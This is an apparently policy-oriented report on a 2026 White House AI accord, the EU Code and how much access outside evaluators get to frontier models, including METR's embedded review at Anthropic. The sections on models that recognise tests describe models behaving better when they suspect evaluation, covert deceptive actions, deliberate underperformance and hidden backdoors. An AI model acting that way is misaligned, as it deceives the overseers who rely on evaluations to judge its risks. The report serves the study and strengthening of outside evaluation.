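The board committee is the only recipient of an auditor's report mentioned in the four layers. They do not require a company to send the report to the government or publish any of it. The text nevertheless promises that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. People outside the company would have to base that confidence on the company's own account of a report they had not read, unless the auditor's contract allowed publication.

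It is still better for auditors to report to an independent committee of directors than to the managers who run the controls. The directors can ask why a problem remains open, and they may worry about liability if they ignore a written warning. But they also have commercial reasons to keep an embarrassing report private, and the accord gives the auditor no one else to report to.

A company that misses a date faces no set penalty. Duball found no announced enforcement mechanism, and Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding". When he talked about catching people who use AI for harm, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball points out that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by businesses and would be the obvious agency to act if a company advertised an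 audit that never happened.

Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to the Straits Times, but he did not name any possible members. For now, the pressure comes mainly from publicity and the task force. That may be enough to get auditors hired on time, since a missing auditor is easy to notice. It is less likely to secure a thorough audit, because outsiders would struggle to tell it from a cursory one.

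### Criticism from the audit industry

Avani Desai, chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, calls the accord encouraging but sees a large gap in it. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

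Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. If major risks fell outside the scope, customers could mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants assessors to report what they examined and what they left out. She also argues that they need enough evidence and the freedom to report unfavourable findings, even when a developer disputes a finding or tries to narrow the scope after a serious flaw turns up.

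Desai thinks the work needs two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and controls. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", so a company can use one without the other.

Patrick Sullivan of the compliance audit firm A-LIGN makes a similar complaint. The accord "needs rules for people like me", according to the full headline of Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He also argues that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

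Both firms sell the kind of service they want the rules to cover. Schellman provides accredited AI assurance, and Desai suggests accreditation as one way to verify an assessor's competence. There is good reason to be careful about this remedy, because strict rules would bring such firms business and might shut out small non-profit testers that know the models better. Their complaint is still easy to check against a one-page text, and Anthropic, which buys these services, had made much the same point about missing standards.

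### The case for a voluntary arrangement

The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and the vice president praised this approach on the day of the signing, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "a form of protection". His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu reported.

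One practical argument is that outsiders don't know enough to supervise the technology. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. The argument has some merit, since few people outside the leading companies have tested an unreleased model. But it is an odd argument for an accord whose third layer depends on outsiders. If the models are that hard to understand, auditors need more access and time, which the accord does not guarantee.

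Speed is a better argument for a voluntary accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier set of congressional AI proposals obsolete, and that consensus was hard to reach. Companies can revise a voluntary standard at their next meeting. The accord also gives them three months after signing to hire auditors, whereas the EU could not enforce its rules until more than a year after publishing its Code. The accord also won the support of Meta and Nvidia, which the Code did not.

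The chief executives mostly argued that safety serves their own interests. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that safety and innovation do not conflict, and that "safety is how trust is earned". This argument holds where customers can see which products are safe, but it is weaker for rare, severe risks, because a company can skimp on safety for years without anyone noticing and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

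Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies signed the accord, both called it a start. But Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, according to Duball.

### The accord beside the EU Code

| | White House accord | EU Code |
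|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | An independent auditor or evaluator that the company chooses | Before release, independent evaluators that the company chooses, with some exemptions; after release, an "adequate number" under published criteria |
| What they see | Not specified; their task is to check whether controls, monitoring and detection work | "Adequate" access to the model, which can include its chain of thought and a helpful-only version |
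| Who reads the result | A committee of the company's board | The AI Office; the public gets at most a summary, but evaluators with access after release may publish their findings, normally after a delay of up to 30 business days |
| What enforces it | Publicity and pressure from the White House | Questions from the AI Office, and fines for breaching the AI Act, though not for breaching the Code itself |

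The four companies that have accepted both codes could use one outside organisation to test their models for dangerous abilities and to check whether their monitoring works, but doing one job would not by itself accomplish the other.

Only the accord calls for Meta and Nvidia to use an outside auditor. How seriously they take this should become clearer once people can see whom they hired and for what. The December deadlines require them to announce a roadmap for their controls and to hire an auditor, but not to name the auditor.

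## How much access does a sound evaluation need, and what does it put at risk?

The access an evaluation needs depends on what the evaluator wants to show. One clear example is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, and she may be able to find it through an ordinary chat window. If she wants to show that the model cannot do it, she has to rule out other reasons for its failure. A safeguard may have blocked the request, her prompts may have been poor, the behaviour may be too rare to have appeared in her tests, or the model may have detected the test and deliberately underperformed. Deeper access, more information and more time each help with some of these problems, but they also expose more of the company's secrets to her.

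Neither code specifies how much access is enough. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an answer for the EU Code, based on companies' published evaluation reports, earlier research, discussions with experts and existing standards such as AEF-1. It treats how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much information they get and how long they have as separate choices, then combines them into three levels.

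### Depth, information and time

At the lowest level of access, a company gives outsiders nothing before release, so they can test only the commercial product. Its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and query limits may leave testers with too few results for a firm conclusion. Testers can also find dangers only after the product is on the market.

Black-box access before release can be much better than this. The company can provide a helpful-only version of the model, the chain of thought, and copies saved at different points in training. It can also let the tester switch off the classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content.

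With grey-box access, the tester can see word probabilities, the classifiers' outputs and some of the model's activations, and can train the model further on data she chooses. White-box access also lets her set the goal of that training. She can do much of this through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, so the company need not hand over a copy of the model even for the deepest testing.

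Charnock and colleagues divide information into four groups: what the company trained the model on, how it deploys the model, what its own tests found, and how its safeguards work. An evaluator who has read the system prompt can tell whether the prompt is the reason a model refuses to discuss toxic chemicals. If she also knows that the training data included a lot of chemistry, she has a reason to investigate further.

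Companies can share more or less of each kind. For their own tests, they may share only statements about the results, which the evaluator has to take on trust. If the company also describes its methods, sample sizes and margins of error, she can judge whether the tests could have found anything. With the full reports and transcripts, she can check whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

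In one to three weeks, evaluators can mostly run existing tests. They rarely have time to design new ones, build the software that lets a model use tools in a test, or repeat runs that failed. Twenty business days or more gives them time for this work. But the company may keep changing the model during that time, so the version it releases may differ from the one the evaluators tested. They would then need time to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

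A company that restricts access in one way can partly compensate by giving more access in another. For instance, word probabilities let an evaluator learn more from fewer runs, which helps when time is short. But a large set of documents is of little use to someone with five days to test a model. Even extensive documentation won't reliably reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Evaluators have a better chance of finding one by examining the model's internals.

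### What evaluators can conclude at each level

The three levels are cumulative, so AL2 includes everything in AL1, and AL3 includes everything in both.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Black-box queries to several versions, including a helpful-only one; chain of thought; classifiers on or off | Further training on the evaluator's data; control over how the model picks words; word probabilities; classifier responses | All activations, gradients and logits; further training towards a goal the evaluator sets; direct access to classifiers |
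| Information | Topics in the training data; system prompt; the model's tools; statements about internal tests; how the safeguards work and perform | Settings for tools and for generating text; a detailed account of internal test methods | A breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; classifier thresholds; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

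At AL1, an evaluator who finds a dangerous ability can report it with confidence. If she finds none, she can conclude only that the methods she tried did not bring one out. The helpful-only version largely rules out refusals as the reason, and the chain of thought may show whether the model was unable to do a task or chose not to. But she can try a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and she cannot find out what the model would do after further training. Charnock and colleagues think this level might suit minor updates and models that pose little systemic risk.

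Their description of AL1 does not quite match what they include in it. They write that evaluators get "minimal time", too little to design or repeat tests, yet they allow the same 20 business days as at AL2. They also call the information minimal, although it covers the design and performance of the safeguards in some detail. An evaluator with only a week of black-box access therefore falls short of AL1.

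At AL2, a negative result is stronger evidence. If a model still fails at a task after an expert has trained it on similar ones, it probably lacks the ability, whereas an untrained model might only have needed a better prompt. Evaluators can also test the safeguards more thoroughly, because they can see how the classifiers respond. They still cannot see clearly how the model represents its situation internally, including whether it has recognised a test without mentioning it. The paper suggests this level for models that are much more capable than their predecessors.

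AL3 lets evaluators look for that kind of recognition and for knowledge the model does not reveal in its answers. They can also check the company's own results against the transcripts. They still could not prove a model safe, because the tools for interpreting its internals may miss or misread something. Most of the evidence for white-box methods comes from models whose weights are public. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no case of outside evaluators trying such methods on a closed model. They recommend AL3 when a release decision depends on the evaluation.

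*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the three levels but moves the raw chain of thought from AL1 to AL2. A contract that promised only "AL1 access" would therefore be ambiguous, and an evaluator would do better to have the company list each item it will provide.

### The chance of missing a rare danger

Evaluators need time to catch rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 run out of every 1,000, and an evaluator can manage 100 runs a day. Each run has a 0.999 chance of looking harmless, so the chance that all 500 runs in five days look harmless is 0.999^500, or about 61%. An evaluator with only five days would therefore probably miss the behaviour.

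| Days of testing | Runs | Chance of missing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 61% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 14% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 5% |

A behaviour this rare can still matter. If people used the model for a million similar tasks a day, it would occur about 1,000 times a day.

The evaluator can also use a clean result to estimate an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs. If she has seen nothing in 500 runs, she can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1 run in 167. After 2,000 clean runs, the limit is about 1 in 670. Reporting this limit is more informative than reporting only that she found no dangerous behaviour.

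The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the behaviour is equally likely in each, and that the evaluator recognises it whenever it occurs. If she noticed it only half the time, her chance of missing it over 20 days would rise from 14% to 37%. The calculation also assumes that she starts testing on the first morning. If she spent three of her five days setting up, she would complete only 200 runs and have an 82% chance of missing the behaviour.

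Two further assumptions are harder to check. One is that her tests resemble real use closely enough to trigger the behaviour at the same rate. The other is that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises that it is being tested.

The number of runs matters more here than the number of days. At 400 runs a day, the evaluator would get as many results in five days as she would in 20 days at 100 runs a day. She would still have less time to design good tests and read the transcripts, so a higher daily limit only partly makes up for a shorter visit.

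Word probabilities can save even more time for some questions. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer to a prompt once in 1,000 runs, the evaluator may be able to read that probability directly instead of rerunning the prompt until the answer appears. This is less practical when a model works through a long task, because the dangerous behaviour may depend on hundreds of earlier choices.

The EU Code supports this statistical approach. It requires evaluations to have "internal validity", and Samwald and colleagues list large enough samples and statistical power among the ways to demonstrate it. Power is the chance that a test will detect something that is there. In the example, power is 39% after five days and 86% after 20, so the shorter test would be hard to defend.

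### Models that recognise tests

More runs do not help if the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an evaluation company that specialises in detecting deception by AI models, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) that this problem makes black-box testing inadequate for loss-of-control risks. It wrote the piece with AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing.

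Developers reported that several recent models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, had speculated in their chains of thought that they were being tested. An evaluator can spot such remarks if the company lets her read the reasoning, but she needs to be able to edit that reasoning to find out whether the remarks affect the model's behaviour.

When Apollo Research and OpenAI removed reasoning about being in a test from OpenAI's o3, the model's rate of covert actions, which are a sign of deception, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test would still have revealed the behaviour, but would have greatly understated how common it was when the model did not suspect a test.

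Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition the model put into words. With another method, which turns activations into written explanations, it found such signs 16% of the time. Because the methods differ, these figures don't establish a trend, but they do show that an evaluator who relies on the chain of thought could miss most cases.

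In the invented example, suppose the model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well when it does. The dangerous behaviour would then appear in only 1 test run in 10,000, and an evaluator who spent 20 days on 2,000 runs would have an 82% chance of missing it. If the model recognised every test, she would never find the behaviour by running tests.

Apollo Research therefore asks that evaluators get more than ordinary query access. It says they should see the raw chain of thought, get versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and be able to train it further. They should also see the model's activations, to look for signs of deception or test recognition that it does not express. If a company can suppress the internal signals linked to recognising a test, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Anthropic suppressed such signals in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found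 some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

The proposal also includes a general rule that outsiders should get access equivalent to any kind the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that outsiders do not need it or that an alternative works as well. The request is modest in that the company has already built the tools. The rule would be less useful at a company whose own tests were superficial.

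The evidence is strong enough to justify deeper access for loss-of-control tests, but it does not show that all black-box testing is worthless. Apollo Research says evaluators should always assume that models recognise tests and that this materially affects black-box results. That is a sensible precaution, but the effect will vary. A model is less able to hide an ability that an evaluator has trained it to display, and a dangerous result is still a warning even if the model suspected a test. Apollo also does this kind of evaluation for a living, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

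### Do the levels match the EU Code's standards?

Charnock and colleagues believe that AL1 corresponds to "best practice" under the Code, AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. These phrases come from the Code's definition of "appropriate", which can cover all three kinds of measure if they are suitable and necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

This definition is difficult to apply to access as a whole. Samwald and colleagues promise evaluators "adequate" access, a word their glossary does not define, and use "as appropriate" only for particular items such as gradients and training data. The three standards can help settle what is adequate, but they are not an official scale.

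The glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept among themselves as best for assessing and reducing the risks, so evaluators and academics have no say. If the companies agreed that two weeks of black-box testing was the best method available, it would count as best practice even if every outside evaluator disagreed.

AL1 fits the definition only in part. Companies commonly offer black-box access before release, but Charnock and colleagues also note that evaluators of some Claude models had only about a week, so 20 business days was hardly normal. They took that figure from the Code, and relied partly on its rules for access after release to infer that evaluators should get a helpful-only model. Although signatories arguably accepted these terms by signing, AL1 is closer to Charnock and colleagues' reading of the Code's minimum than to what companies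 do.

AL1 may also be too low a minimum for leading models. In the Code's recitals, the signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Appendix 3.2 also requires at least state-of-the-art techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and its examples include further training, which AL1 does not allow. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that best practice may not be enough to comply.

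There is a different reason to doubt that AL2 matches the state of the art. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of "relevant research, governance, and technology", which is not limited to the access companies have given outsiders. Yet the paper bases AL2 largely on access that companies had granted before, and places white-box methods in AL3 because outsiders had not tried them on closed models. The state of the art should also include research on open models and Anthropic's internal work on test recognition. Appendix 3.4 already lists activations, gradients and logits among the things evaluators may need.

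Some of AL3 is therefore probably already state of the art, at least for loss-of-control tests. Apollo Research suggests that official guidelines could settle this by clarifying what state-of-the-art access means under the AI Act. The paper that proposes the three levels describes them as likely to be revised, and acknowledges that they had to be based on public information and on a Code that is open to interpretation.

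Companies will have to defend their own interpretation if the AI Office asks. Under Measure 10.1, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must keep a record of why it chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method. A company that gave its evaluators only AL1 access to its leading model could therefore have to explain why it thought that was enough.

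### What deeper access puts at risk

Companies have their own reasons for limiting evaluators' access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, set these out in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights.

How much access an assessor needs depends on what they are assessing. An assessor who checks whether a company's conclusions follow from its evidence may need only documents. One who repeats the company's tests needs a model nearly identical to the one the company tested, and one who tests whether the safeguards protect the public needs a version with those safeguards switched on. The Frontier Model Forum is right that giving every assessor full access would be wasteful.

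It is less convincing on tests of what a model can do. It suggests that a representative version and existing documents may be enough, and that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". A helpful-only version is closer to necessary for these tests, because refusals can otherwise hide what the model can do.

A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, examined the security risks in more detail. The project, which Google supported, drew on 39 experts, including people from AI companies, evaluation organisations and cybersecurity. Hurel and colleagues rated each kind of access by how much it could contribute to each kind of harm. Access that lets an outsider alter a model was the riskiest. Ordinary queries were among the least risky, but no kind of access was free of risk.

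They caution that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their real examples mostly involve customers, contractors, employees or outside criminals rather than safety evaluators. The scarcity of evaluators in these examples is only weak evidence that evaluators are safe, because companies disclose few such incidents and few outsiders have had deep access.

**Trade secrets.** An evaluator may learn enough about a company's data and training methods to help a competitor build a similar model. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who works for several developers could carry knowledge from one to another without realising it, and that the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its design.

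The usual remedies are to share only what each test requires, remove details that do not affect the results, and have evaluators read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room on the company's premises. Other industries routinely use document rooms and confidentiality agreements, so these could work now. But an evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement will still know what she has learned, and an overly broad agreement may also stop her from publishing her findings. The agreement should cover the company's secrets but not her conclusions about risk.

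The theft of a model's weights is the most serious loss. Hurel and colleagues expect the main threats to be competitors and groups working for governments, but they give one example that involved approved researchers. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to selected outsiders, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

An interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers avoids this problem, because the researchers never receive a copy. Such interfaces already work at commercial scale for queries and some further training. Microsoft's cloud service, for instance, has let customers fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o. Interfaces for viewing and changing a model's internals are less established, and companies would need to limit what people could extract through them.

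Someone who uses a model through an interface can still try to train an imitation on its answers, but so can ordinary customers. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have done this through OpenAI's public interface. The taskforce recommends limiting access to the interface and reviewing patterns of use.

Limiting output and reviewing queries can both interfere with an evaluation. The EU Code suggests limiting the rate of output from interfaces that reach unreleased weights, but a low limit would reduce the number of test runs and make rare dangers easier to miss. The company could set the limit to suit the evaluator's test plan. Before release, a company also needs the evaluator's permission to review queries, because the Code forbids storing or analysing test inputs and outputs without it. The evaluator could agree to a security log that records who connected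 and how much they used the model, but not what they asked.

**Misuse of unguarded versions.** A dishonest evaluator, or a criminal who stole an evaluator's password, could use a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack. The risk continues after the test if the company forgets to close the evaluator's account.

Companies can reduce the security risk of outside access by checking who will use the model, requiring a physical security key to log in, and setting accounts to expire automatically. These are ordinary cybersecurity measures that already work for large numbers of users. Expiry dates need some care when evaluators are entitled to continuing access after release, since a forgotten renewal could interrupt their work.

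Opinions differ on how risky it is to let evaluators train a model further. Charnock and colleagues write that AL2, which includes such training, is unlikely to pose significant security risks and is "clearly within reach" for companies. Hurel and colleagues give the ability to alter a model their highest rating for several kinds of harm. The two assessments differ partly because Hurel and colleagues' category also includes the much deeper changes possible at AL3.

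The danger also depends on which copy the evaluator alters. An evaluator who could change the model that customers use might damage it for everyone. Using an isolated copy that the company deletes afterwards avoids this, though someone could still misuse or steal the altered copy. The taskforce recommends confining further training to an isolated environment, and with that precaution the more optimistic view of AL2 seems reasonable.

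Employees have to prepare the model for outside evaluators, supervise them and answer their questions, often in the busy weeks before a launch. Repeating a company's tests can also take a great deal of computing power. According to the Frontier Model Forum, few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, so a company may spend time finding one.

A company can appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation, and standard terms would save it from negotiating every contract from scratch. Charnock and colleagues add that companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires, which suggests to them that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks. This is not a strong argument, because companies may choose the assessments that are cheapest or most flattering.

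Some security measures make the shortage of staff worse. Having evaluators work on the company's premises protects its secrets well, but staff have to vet them, prepare a room and supervise the work. It also favours evaluators who live nearby or can afford to travel. A company could manage this for two or three teams before a launch, but probably not for dozens.

### Secure enclaves

Secure enclaves could eventually allow deep access with less supervision. An enclave is a protected area of computer hardware that shields the data inside it, even from the people who run the machine. In principle, a company could load its model into an enclave and an evaluator could run her tests there. She would receive the results without seeing the model's weights, and the company would not see her test questions.

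The technology is not yet ready for this at the scale of a leading model. Charnock and colleagues write that enclaves and similar tools probably need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate. Everyone involved also has to be online at the same time. Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique that would let a company prove a claim about its model or data without revealing either, have the same efficiency problem.

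Advocates of deeper access and the companies agree that secure test environments still need work. Apollo Research expects sensitive tests to take place in isolated environments but leaves the technical details to future research, and the Frontier Model Forum lists secure environments among the things the field still has to develop. The EU Code may speed up that development, because it asks signatories to protect unreleased weights with hardware of this kind where appropriate. Until the hardware is ready, outsiders who need white-box access will have to use a company's own interfaces or work on its premises, and only a few will be able to do so at once.

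## What access have outside evaluators been given in practice?

Most outside evaluators have worked through an API for a few days or weeks before a model's release, and the developer has usually kept some control over what the evaluators published. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting a few organisations work on their premises. METR learned far more this way at Anthropic than it could have by querying a model, but it could not publish most of its best evidence.

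### GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compared eight developers' practices with the EU Code's terms on outside evaluation. The Institute used published documents and the companies' survey answers. OpenAI named nine organisations that had tested GPT-5, including METR, Apollo Research, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

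The deepest access that any of the nine outside evaluators received was to a helpful-only version of GPT-5 and to a version with its safety filters off. OpenAI also supplied early copies of the model and the versions it was considering for launch. No evaluator had more than three weeks (15 business days) of continuous access before release, which is less than the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example. OpenAI's employees were already using GPT-5 widely by the time the evaluators finished.

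METR examined whether GPT-5 could automate AI research, copy itself and operate outside its developer's control, or commit sabotage. It worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything it had learned before the model's release. METR did publish its full report, but OpenAI had the final say over the excerpts in its system card, the document a developer publishes at launch about a model's abilities and risks. Evaluators who tested the model separately after its release could publish without OpenAI's approval.

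OpenAI offered to keep no record of the evaluators' prompts and results if they asked and it was technically feasible. The Code makes keeping no record the default for tests before release.

Evaluators had less time with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AISI received an early copy on 22 September 2025 and Anthropic released the model on 29 September, which left at most five business days for testing before launch. The institute looked for problems such as self-preservation, and changed key features of its test scenarios to see which affected the model's behaviour. Apollo Research also tested a pre-release copy, looking for strategic deception and for signs that the model recognised tests.

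Both organisations sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings. Anthropic tried to reproduce these findings and compared them with its own results for the early and final versions. This partly made up for the evaluators not having tested the final version. The evaluators could publish independently, but only after Anthropic had reviewed the text and made any redactions.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

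A year later, METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before its release, through an API that showed the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). This was twice as long as the UK AISI had with Sonnet 4.5 before launch, but half as long as the example period in the Code.

The short test mattered less than it might have, because METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic. The company provided the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about the model's abilities and the factors that might control them, and let METR interview a member of the team that tracks AI's effect on the company's research. METR also ran a few tests of its own, including one that required the model to do open-ended research and write a report, and a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

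This approach let METR consider far more results than it could have produced in two weeks, but it also required METR to trust that Anthropic had run most of the tests properly. METR described its assessment as preliminary.

METR did the work under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary for the system card. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. METR could presumably have refused to approve a version it disagreed with, but readers of the final text cannot tell what Anthropic changed.

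### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are acceptably safe. In October 2025, it published a review of a report on the risk of sabotage by an Anthropic model (METR, 2025). METR obtained non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR concluded that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and other materials.

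A third review was much more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought was too small and vague to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

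METR based its own view partly on newer evidence, including its tests of Opus 4.6. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, and it published its review of the original alongside an updated one. METR could therefore publicly criticise a company it depended on for access.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that Anthropic's argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right not to publish it.

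### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) rejected the comparison with bank regulators because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. The objection is fair, since Anthropic can end METR's access but a bank cannot end its regulator's. Embedded evaluators can still publish what they discover, which is useful even if they cannot order the company to act.

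Anthropic announced in October that it had started to carry out the promise. It gave six METR employees company equipment and office space, and let them use internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

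Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Instead, evaluators would see this information and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. METR's next publication showed that sharing this evidence can be difficult.

### How fast AI research is accelerating at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to understand one model before the next arrives. The speedup is also hard to study from outside because the newest models may only be used internally.

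METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. They held around 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

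*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw benchmark scores for models Anthropic had not released, internal measurements from their training, and the dates when most employees could start using them. METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. It could therefore study Anthropic's records in great depth but not test the newest models, which is almost the reverse of what most evaluators do before a release.

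Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

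The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

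METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's model improvement. If the overall rate had doubled and the effects of the different causes were additive, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest.

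Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the training run, and she may learn nothing from it. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers had seen early signs that this might change soon.

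In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

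METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This finding is probably the clearest benefit of the deeper access. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its own best estimate, but outsiders could not have known how close that estimate was to 2.

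### What the redactions left readers able to check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative for its conclusions.

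METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Those it could not discuss included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and research bottlenecks. Some were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Readers can see how METR collected its evidence and how uncertain it was, and they can try a similar analysis on released models using the public version of Epoch's index. But they cannot check why METR settled on a doubling. The benchmark estimates alone range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so the other evidence probably influenced the final judgement considerably, and Anthropic hid much of that evidence. The 80% figure is just as hard to check. Even Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

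People who repeat the conclusion can also drop the uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It left out that METR's figure was for well-specified tasks. METR was unsure how far gains on those tasks carry over to broader real-world abilities.

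Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious reason, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing details that speed it up could reduce safety.

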